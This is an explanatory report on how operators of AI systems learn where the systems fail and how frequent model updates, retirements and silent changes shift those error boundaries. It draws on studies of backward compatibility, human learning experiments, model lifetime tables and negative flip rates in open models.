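# How operators build knowledge of failure modes in rapidly updated AI systems

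## What operators need to know and what an update changes

Hospitals, software companies and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose mistakes tend to follow patterns. An operator is a person or organisation that runs such a system in its work and must decide when to rely on it, when to check it and when to stop it. Operators may build the system themselves, but they often pay another company for access to it. A failure mode is a recurring way in which the system goes wrong, such as misreading handwritten doses, described specifically enough that someone can recognise it or guard against it. Operators learn many failure modes only by using the system, while developers keep changing it.

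Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, simplified the operator's work to a cycle of four steps. A case arrives, the AI recommends an action, the person accepts the recommendation or does something else, and the outcome brings a reward or a penalty. The person learns from these outcomes and, after enough cycles, has some idea of the error boundary, which separates the inputs the system handles correctly from those on which it errs. This idea is the person's mental model. In its simplest form, it is a function m that assigns "true" to every input x on which the person trusts the system and "false" to the rest. People build it from a limited number of cases, so it matches the real boundary only roughly.

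Their example is a doctor who decides which patients should enter a costly support programme after leaving hospital. An AI system predicts who will need readmission and is right 95% of the time. After a year, the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a replacement that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may make wrong decisions about those patients because she still trusts the system on them.

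A more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the old system misjudges 50 patients in 1,000, all of them younger, and the doctor reviews every younger patient herself and corrects all 50 errors. The new system misjudges only 20, but all 20 are elderly, and she accepts its advice on every one. Wrong decisions rise from zero to 20 even though the system makes fewer than half as many errors. She also keeps reviewing younger patients who no longer need it. In practice, doctors miss some errors and updates spread new errors more widely, so the net effect can go either way.

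Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a mental model if the new version is right on every input where the person trusts the system and the old version was right. Write h₁ and h₂ for the two versions, and A(x, u) for "u is the appropriate action on input x". The condition is then:

m(x) ∧ A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)), for every x.

The condition does not include overall accuracy. An update can raise accuracy and still break the condition, as in the hospital, while a less accurate version can satisfy it if the new errors occur where the person was already checking. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) pointed out that developers had been choosing updates by the performance of the model alone. Developers cannot distinguish the two cases by that measure.

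### What can change under one product name

The hospital's developer swapped one classifier for another. Current AI products have more parts, so "version" here means one fixed state of the whole deployed system: the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the instructions it receives, its settings and the surrounding software. Changing any of these makes a new version, even if the name users see stays the same.

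A model's weights are the easiest part to keep fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing Claude model ID, and an updated model gets a new ID. Programmers can therefore stay on one model by writing its ID into every request, a practice known as pinning. However, the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that samples the output can all change under a fixed ID, and Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model begins to behave differently.

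Other names can refer to different models over time or for different users. OpenAI offers programmers the name "chat-latest" for a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and its *Changelog* shows that the model behind this name changed three times between June and October 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI updated the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name. Anthropic says the "best" option in Claude Code, its programming assistant, selects a Fable model for users who have access to one and an Opus model for everyone else, so two colleagues with the same setting may be learning about different models.

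Instructions, reasoning effort and surrounding software can change with no new model at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in the spring of 2026:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen.
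- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug the software cleared it again at every turn, and the assistant lost track of why it had taken earlier steps.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request, limiting most final answers to 100 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop with the line in place.

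Anthropic describes a notice and a way to reverse the change only for the first one. A dialog box explained the new default, and users could raise the effort again with a command, though most kept the new default. For the bug and the added line, users had to wait for Anthropic to make repairs. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. Customers who used the models through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model, had none of these problems. They write their own instructions and can set the effort themselves. How much of a version an operator can see or repair depends a good deal on whether the operator bought a finished product or built one.

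Operators who build their own product don't have full control either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the API has rejected any non-default "temperature", a setting for the randomness of the output, since Claude Opus 4.7. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. After the fix, any conclusion from those three days that the two models were poor at reading images was out of date.

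Changes to an agent's tools can also change how it fails. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent, a program that works through tasks with files and a web browser, with a new release. The old agent edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces a range of lines. Google told customers who ran the agent on its servers and read only the final text that they only needed to change the agent's name. That advice is sound for software compatibility, but a team used to looking for passages lost in a rewrite would now do better to look for edits in the wrong place.

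Finally, routing determines which model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some sensitive topics, so one conversation could cross the error boundaries of two models. Programmers using the API get a visible refusal instead and can choose whether to send the request to another model. By contrast, Google's API has automatically sent requests that name Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.7 Flash to those models' successors since 8 October 2026. On the company's separate cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google. The error interrupts work, but operators are likely to notice it.

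These layers are difficult to tell apart from outside. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent update, meaning a version change that operators are not told about. They may be right, but one failure is weak evidence. They note that new weights, revised safety rules, a change in the serving system and ordinary randomness in a model's answers can all produce the same symptom.

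### How long a version lasts

Pinning works until the provider withdraws the model. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of shutdowns, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and Google's release notes. The latest Google date comes from a copy of those notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the starting date is the one in the model's full name, which can be a few days before the public launch.

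| Provider | Model | Start | End of service in the API | Life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
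| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 (rerouted) | 17 months |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 (rerouted) | 8 weeks |

Eleven Claude models with a date in their name have retirement dates between July 2025 and November 2026. Their median life is 14 months, with a range of 12 to 25. The median is 18 months for the 13 dated OpenAI text models that are due to be shut down between December 2026 and April 2027. Google's full releases in the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 families mostly fit the same pattern, but some of its recent models do not. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October 2026, is replaced on 15 December, after nine weeks. Such short lives do not yet prove a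 general trend, because a model released in 2026 can appear among retired models only if its life was short. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, is still in service. For an operator who pins a model version, 12 to 18 months is a fair estimate of how long it will remain available.

An operator who always moves to the newest model has much less time. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to its *Release notes*. The gaps range from 42 to 73 days and average 60. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later; GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Access can also stop without a successor. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June and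 restored it on 1 July.

The time operators have to prepare for a forced move varies just as widely. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models in its API and Anthropic gives at least 60 days, while Google gave two weeks' notice of the rerouting of Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI says that customised assistants in ChatGPT built on a retired model move automatically to the closest newer one.

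### Whether experience can keep up

The doctor's year of learning looks long given these dates. If she had pinned a model with a life of 14 months, she would have had two months left to use what she knew. If she had followed the Opus line for a year from November 2025, she would have worked with six models. Rare failures give even more reason for pessimism. An operator needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of meeting a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. At 20 cases a day, that takes 150 working days, more than twice as long as the average Opus model stayed the newest, and the operator may still not recognise the failure when it occurs.

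Outdated knowledge can also be worse than none. A doctor new to the system would have had no reason to exempt elderly patients from review, and might have caught the errors that her experienced colleague let through. The experienced doctor has no way to tell from her daily routine that her rule no longer holds, especially if the update was unannounced.

However, operators who handle many cases can learn a new version's errors quickly. A company that processes 2,000 documents a day reaches 3,000 cases in a day and a half. More importantly, much of what operators know may not be about one version's error boundary. The doctor also knows which patient records are usually incomplete, which kind of wrong decision does more harm and who can give a second opinion, and a new classifier doesn't change any of that. Organisations also keep their checking routines and records of past cases after an update,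 and successive models may share weaknesses.

The small test by Chishti and colleagues gives this view some support. Across the Claude models they compared, database and authentication functions stayed stable, but tasks that called for structured data in a set format drifted more. One model wrapped its output in extra metadata, and another wrote JavaScript where the researchers expected Python. A company that remembered only its old model's particular fault would have been looking for the wrong thing, whereas testing the format of every output was a safeguard that did not depend on the model. The test used only 25 hand-written prompts, so it cannot show how often experience with one model carries over to another.

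So the disagreement is partly about how much of an operator's experience concerns one version, and how much concerns the family of systems, the task and the organisation. It is also about whether operators can tell which is which. The doctor's rule, "Trust it on elderly patients", was a fact about one classifier. Her year with that classifier gave her no way to find this out, because elderly patients' cases might have been easier for any classifier to predict.

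## How people learn where an AI system fails

The doctor in the readmission example took a year to work out when to trust her classifier. This kind of learning is hard even if the classifier is never updated. Each pass through the learning loop (recommendation, decision, outcome) helps her only if she finds out the outcome and connects it to the right feature of the patient. She also can't learn about a failure that hasn't happened yet.

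### A game with a hidden error rule

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people learn where an AI fails. Players on an assembly line decided whether each passing object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the player could accept it or click a "compute" button to get the correct one. Accepting a correct recommendation paid 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing paid nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object, since gains and losses balance at 80% (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning where Marvin erred.

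The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, and paid them an average of $20 an hour. To remove spam, they discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. They used regret to measure learning. Regret is the difference between what a player who knew Marvin's error boundary would have earned and what the average worker earned, and it fell over the rounds.

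Marvin erred on every small circle and on nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, but she went on accepting small blue circles until she had lost money on several. Later she wrongly accepted another small red one. After that she overrode Marvin on all small circles and played perfectly. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Her early rule covered too few of Marvin's errors, and each one she missed cost her 16 cents. If she had instead overridden Marvin on every small shape, she would have given up only 4 cents each time Marvin was right, so it is safer to start with a rule that is too broad when errors are expensive.

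Workers learned simple boundaries more easily. They scored higher when Marvin erred on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as objects had more visible features, since each feature adds possible explanations for an error. With the number of features held constant, workers did better when the combination had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. A narrower combination also covers fewer kinds of object, so failing to learn it may have lowered scores less.

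Random errors hurt workers' decisions more, at least when they occurred on both sides of the boundary. In three conditions, Marvin was always right on objects outside the error rule and wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of those inside it. The share of workers who decided correctly rose over time to 100%, although in the 70% condition many workers distrusted Marvin on objects it got right. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects inside the rule and 15% of those outside it, and the share of correct decisions stayed close to 50%. This may be partly because accepting a recommendation outside the rule earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers lost very little if they stopped using Marvin and computed every answer themselves.

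The game can't show how fast people learn at work. Players got a result after every choice, and Marvin erred often enough for a player to encounter several errors in one session. The "compute" button was free and never wrong, while a doctor's own review takes time and can miss things. Discarding the lowest quarter of players probably removed some honest but slow learners. The error rule also stayed the same throughout, unlike in a companion experiment that updated the system halfway through the game. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the measured speed of learning, because all the conditions shared these simplifications.

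Real operators also have different information than the system does. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes their medication, which the electronic record often omits, while the system may have more recent test results. An error that follows a strict rule in the system's data can then look random to the doctor, whose situation resembles the fourth condition.

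### Generalising from a few answers

People can ask a language model almost anything, so they have far more than three or four features to consider. They have to guess from a few answers how the model will do on everything else. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and then could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept the same estimate. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples from 79 test tasks.

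A statistical model trained on the responses put the chance that people would revise their beliefs at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs it predicted with the actual performance of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. For users who required 99% confidence, it came last, because its good answers led people to expect too much elsewhere. The margin was small, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model on a scale from 0 to 1, and all eight models are now obsolete. The mechanism is still plausible for newer models, since more impressive answers give users more occasions to overestimate the model that produced them.

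People predict where an AI system will fail partly by how hard the task is for humans, which is one of the main cues they use. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% and people 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Other participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on those problems. They also lowered their opinion of it more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. Judging a student this way is sensible, but it misled participants about where ChatGPT made errors.

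Even with feedback, some participants did not learn when to use the AI. In one experiment, they made 60 choices between a human and the AI, half for easy problems and half for hard ones, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and a chat-like manner, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up using the AI for both. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% found the best policy and 15% used the AI for both.

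Participants' wrong choices may partly reflect how little evidence they had. If a participant split the 30 easy problems evenly between human and AI, the standard error on the difference in success rates would be about 16 points, more than the true difference of 12, so even someone who analysed the results perfectly would often have chosen wrongly. That doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, who had the same kind of evidence, though each group had fewer than 60 people. A more defensible conclusion is that 60 cases with immediate feedback are too few for people to detect a moderate difference in reliability, and that a human-like presentation makes it even harder to detect.

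Dreyfuss and Raux also found that a bizarre mistake can stop people learning altogether. They showed current and expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot, some of which were understandable misreadings of the question and others bizarre. Parents who saw the bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot 39% of the time, against 49% for those who saw the understandable ones, and 1.3% went on to use it, against 3.3%. Parents who didn't go on to use the chatbot could not learn that its answers were usually helpful.

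More routine evidence moves people too little. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant for ten rounds on each of three tasks. They set it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every round and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right. The researchers compared each revision with the step that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would prescribe:

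step = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief before the round, t is the number of the round, and n₀ is the number of earlier cases the person's starting belief is worth. If someone starts at 70% with a belief worth nine cases, one failure should lower that belief by 0.7/10, or 7 percentage points. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but on average only about half as far as the formula required, so this person's belief would drop by about 3.5 points.

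Participants also carried impressions between tasks. Someone who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error, which is correct for their simulation because accuracy on one task was unrelated to accuracy on another. In a real product, the same model may handle all three tasks, in which case some carry-over is reasonable.

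The findings on striking errors and on slow revision can both be true if people overreact to failures that would be shameful in a human and underreact to an ordinary run of successes and failures. An operator with that tendency would remember a bizarre answer but miss a pattern that emerges gradually across plausible ones.

### Errors that come and go

A language model may also answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy, such as a request to count the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%.

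Some of that drop is expected, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time. But the same five models got every family right at least once when they had four attempts, so an operator could not separate the questions they can answer from those they can't. The error boundary is blurred, as it was in the hardest version of the assembly-line game.

A quick check is unreliable when a model fails only some of the time. If a model gets a certain kind of invoice wrong one time in ten, an operator who tries it three times has a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing three correct answers, and may conclude that the model handles such invoices correctly. Another operator who sees the error on the first try may repeat the request, get the right answer and dismiss the failure as a fluke.

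Operators can still learn from such errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text. A rule to check anything that depends on a picture would be useful, even though no one can predict which picture will cause trouble. The percentages do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. They chose questions that operators would be unlikely to check.

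### Whether experienced users get better results

Long-standing users do slightly better than newcomers, as we would expect if people learn from use. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country.

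Anthropic suggests that longer-term users may get better results because they learn by doing. It also notes that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. The results depend on Claude's own judgment of whether each conversation succeeded. Anyone who had used Claude for six months had seen the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so if they did learn something, it was probably more about how to ask and what to check than about one version's errors.

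Knowing the subject seems to matter more than long experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never programmed. Novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above.

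The difference was also large in sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Experts reached verified success in 15% of these sessions and novices in 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This fits the learning loop, because someone who knows what a correct result looks like can recognise a wrong one. However, the model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by who corrected whom. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert, which would exaggerate the effect.

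Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, cites records from millions of sessions in which experienced users let the program act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned which moments need their attention, but they may also be giving it longer and harder jobs, which offer more reasons to interrupt.

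### How much use it takes to meet a rare failure

Even an attentive expert can't learn from a failure that hasn't occurred. Suppose a failure affects a share p of tasks, independently of one another. The chance that one task escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that n tasks all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the chance of not seeing it in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an operator to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the operator needs about 3/p uses.

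A team that gives an AI system 50 tasks a day completes 3,000 tasks on a version that lasts 60 days, which is about how long the average Opus model stayed the newest.

| Failure rate | Tasks for a 95% chance of meeting it | Days needed at 50 a day | Chance of meeting it in 60 days | Chance of meeting it twice or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 12 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 120 | 78% | 44% |
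| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 14% | 1% |

The last column matters because one bad result seldom reveals a pattern. The worker in the assembly-line game needed several losses to work out that small circles were the problem, and she had only three features to consider. The team will probably not see a second example of the 1-in-2,000 failure before the version changes. They will most likely never encounter the 1-in-20,000 failure, although it will happen many times a day across the customers of a provider that handles millions of daily tasks.

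The same formula applies if the team completes all 3,000 tasks without a failure. The team can then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is reassuring for drafting emails but not for calculating doses.

Real failures are not spread evenly, which can make them easier or harder to notice. If a fault affects one kind of document that the team handles every day, examples will arrive close together and the pattern will be easier to see. But a fault in handling annual accounts will stay hidden in a version used only from June to August if the team has no annual accounts to process in those months, however many other tasks it completes.

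### When feedback is late or never comes

The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every failure as soon as it happens, which can be far from true. The readmission classifier predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, so the doctor must wait up to 30 days to find out whether it was right. If a version lasts 60 days, only the patients who left hospital in the first 30 have complete outcomes before it is replaced. At 50 patients a day, that leaves 1,500 usable cases instead of 3,000, and the chance of having seen a 1-in-2,000 failure falls from 78% to 53%.

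A doctor who acts on a system's prediction can change the outcome she would use to check it. If the system predicts a readmission, she enrols the patient in a support programme, and the patient stays well, then either the prediction was wrong or the programme worked. She can't tell which from that patient alone. Lenders have a similar problem. A bank that turns down an applicant on a system's advice never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its staff can learn about loans the system wrongly recommended but hardly anything about those it wrongly advised against.

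In other work, people have the evidence but don't look at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the program's permission requests. Most of these were probably for safe, routine commands, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that removes many of the requests. Even so, a person who clicks "approve" without reading learns nothing about the command.

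Code review offers better evidence that people look less closely as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviewing to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Reviewers who became much more approving also cut their comments the most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

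Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, but they can't be sure because they didn't measure code quality directly. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. Surveys can't settle the question either. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), developers who used agents more trusted them slightly more and were more inclined to trust the agent over themselves, but they may use agents more because they already trust them. Concern about relying too much on AI, which 58% of respondents shared, did not vary with use.

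An operator can get around some of these problems by checking a random sample of accepted outputs, but this is also slow. A team that checks 5% of its 50 daily tasks will have 150 checked cases after 60 days. By the 3/p rule, that is enough to be 95% sure of finding a failure that occurs once in 50 tasks, but far too few for one that occurs once in 2,000.

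## How an update moves the errors

A team that completes 50 tasks a day will see a version's common failures within 60 days. What the team has learned stays true if the next version fails only on cases where the old one failed. The team can't tell whether this is so from average accuracy, which measures only how often a version fails, not on which cases.

### Counting new errors

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for this purpose. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

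C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that everything that worked before the update still works. Operators can then keep relying on the system wherever that was safe before, whatever their mental models of it. A provider can therefore calculate the score without knowing what each customer believes about the system.

Other researchers count the losses. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as:

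F = (cases the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

The new version is either right or wrong on each case the old one got right, so the two numerators add up to the denominator and F = 1 − C.

Suppose an old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a new one gets 930 right, and the compatibility score is 0.96. Of the 900 cases the old version got right, the new version then gets 0.96 × 900 = 864 right and 36 wrong.

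| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Thirty-six of the new version's 70 errors are on cases the old version got right. An operator who had learned the old error boundary perfectly would have checked the 100 cases the old version got wrong and accepted the other 900, making no mistakes. If she continues the same way after the update, she accepts those 36 wrong answers, and 66 of her 100 checks are unnecessary. She still does better than a colleague who accepts everything and lets through all 70 errors, but worse than she did with the less accurate old version.

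The same two accuracy figures are consistent with other scores. If all 70 of the new version's errors were among the 100 cases the old version got wrong, the score would be 1. If all 70 were among the 900 cases the old version got right, it would be 0.92. If the new version's errors were independent of the old version's, the new version would get 7% of those 900 cases wrong, for a score of 0.93.

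*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper from computer vision, divides negative flips by all cases instead of only those the old version got right, which gives 36/1,000 = 3.6% in this example instead of 36/900 = 4%. The gap is small here because the old version was usually right. If it had been right on only a quarter of cases, dividing by all cases would give a rate one-fourth as high.

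### Early measurements

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible a classifier is with its predecessor after ordinary retraining. They trained classifiers to predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay and whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task, they trained one classifier on 200 past cases and its successor on 5,000. They used two standard methods, logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table shows performance as the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

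| Prediction | Method | Performance, old | Performance, new | Compatibility score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital mortality | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
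| Hospital mortality | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved performance, but each also misclassified at least 24% of the cases that the old version had classified correctly. The mortality classifier built with logistic regression did worst, misclassifying 60% of these cases, whereas random guessing would misclassify about half. A shift in the cut-off between "will die" and "will survive" could explain part of that loss, because the performance measure depends only on how a classifier ranks cases. The size of the improvement was a poor guide to how many old successes an update would lose. The neural networks for reoffending and mortality improved by similar amounts, but one lost 47% of the old successes and the other 24%.

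These losses occur because standard training penalises a classifier for its distance from the correct answers and ignores what the previous version did. It therefore doesn't favour a successor that keeps old successes, although some training methods do. A 25-fold increase in data is a drastic update, however, and a classifier trained on 200 cases will have got many of its answers right by luck.

Starting the new version from the old one's weights reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors on inputs that the old version handled correctly. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) reports experiments with this approach on images and film reviews. The new training sets were larger but contained more mistakes, such as the digit 0 labelled as a letter. Overall accuracy rose strongly, but these new errors still occurred, and their number grew as the data became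 noisier.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called almost every number composite. It no longer worked through the steps the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

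The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model which always guesses "prime" would score perfectly on such a test. It tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4's March version nearly always guessed "prime" and its June version nearly always "composite", so neither could do the task. The essay concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability.

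The revised paper used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the fall remained. Both sides may be right, because they chose different composites. The essay's test set excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version could probably recognise even numbers and multiples of five, but little more. An operator could have used that modest skill in March but not in June.

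The dispute over programming was similar. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. Whether the model got worse depends on what the operator does with the output. A programmer who copied code from a chat window gained from the update, but a company whose software ran the answers directly got far fewer that worked.

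Results on a US medical licensing exam are less famous but more informative about how errors move. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of answers changed. Negative flips, where a right answer became wrong, must exceed positive flips by 4.2 points, and the two together can't exceed 12.2% of questions. Negative flips therefore made up between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions, or about 5% to 9% of those answered correctly before the update.

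### Flip rates in open models

Sheng and Lu measured five updates within four families of models whose weights anyone can download. The models have 7 to 9 billion weights and date from late 2023 to April 2025. Each model answered every question once, with randomness turned off. The table gives the negative flip rate in per cent.

| Test | Qwen 2.5→3 | Llama 3→3.1 | Mistral 0.2→0.3 | Qwen 2→2.5 | Gemma 1.1→2 |
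| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science multiple choice) | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

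Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The new version of Gemma scored 14 points higher on MMLU-Pro but failed a quarter of the questions the old version had answered correctly. The new version of Mistral scored 1.8 points higher on MATH but failed more than half of the problems the old version had solved (248 of 449).

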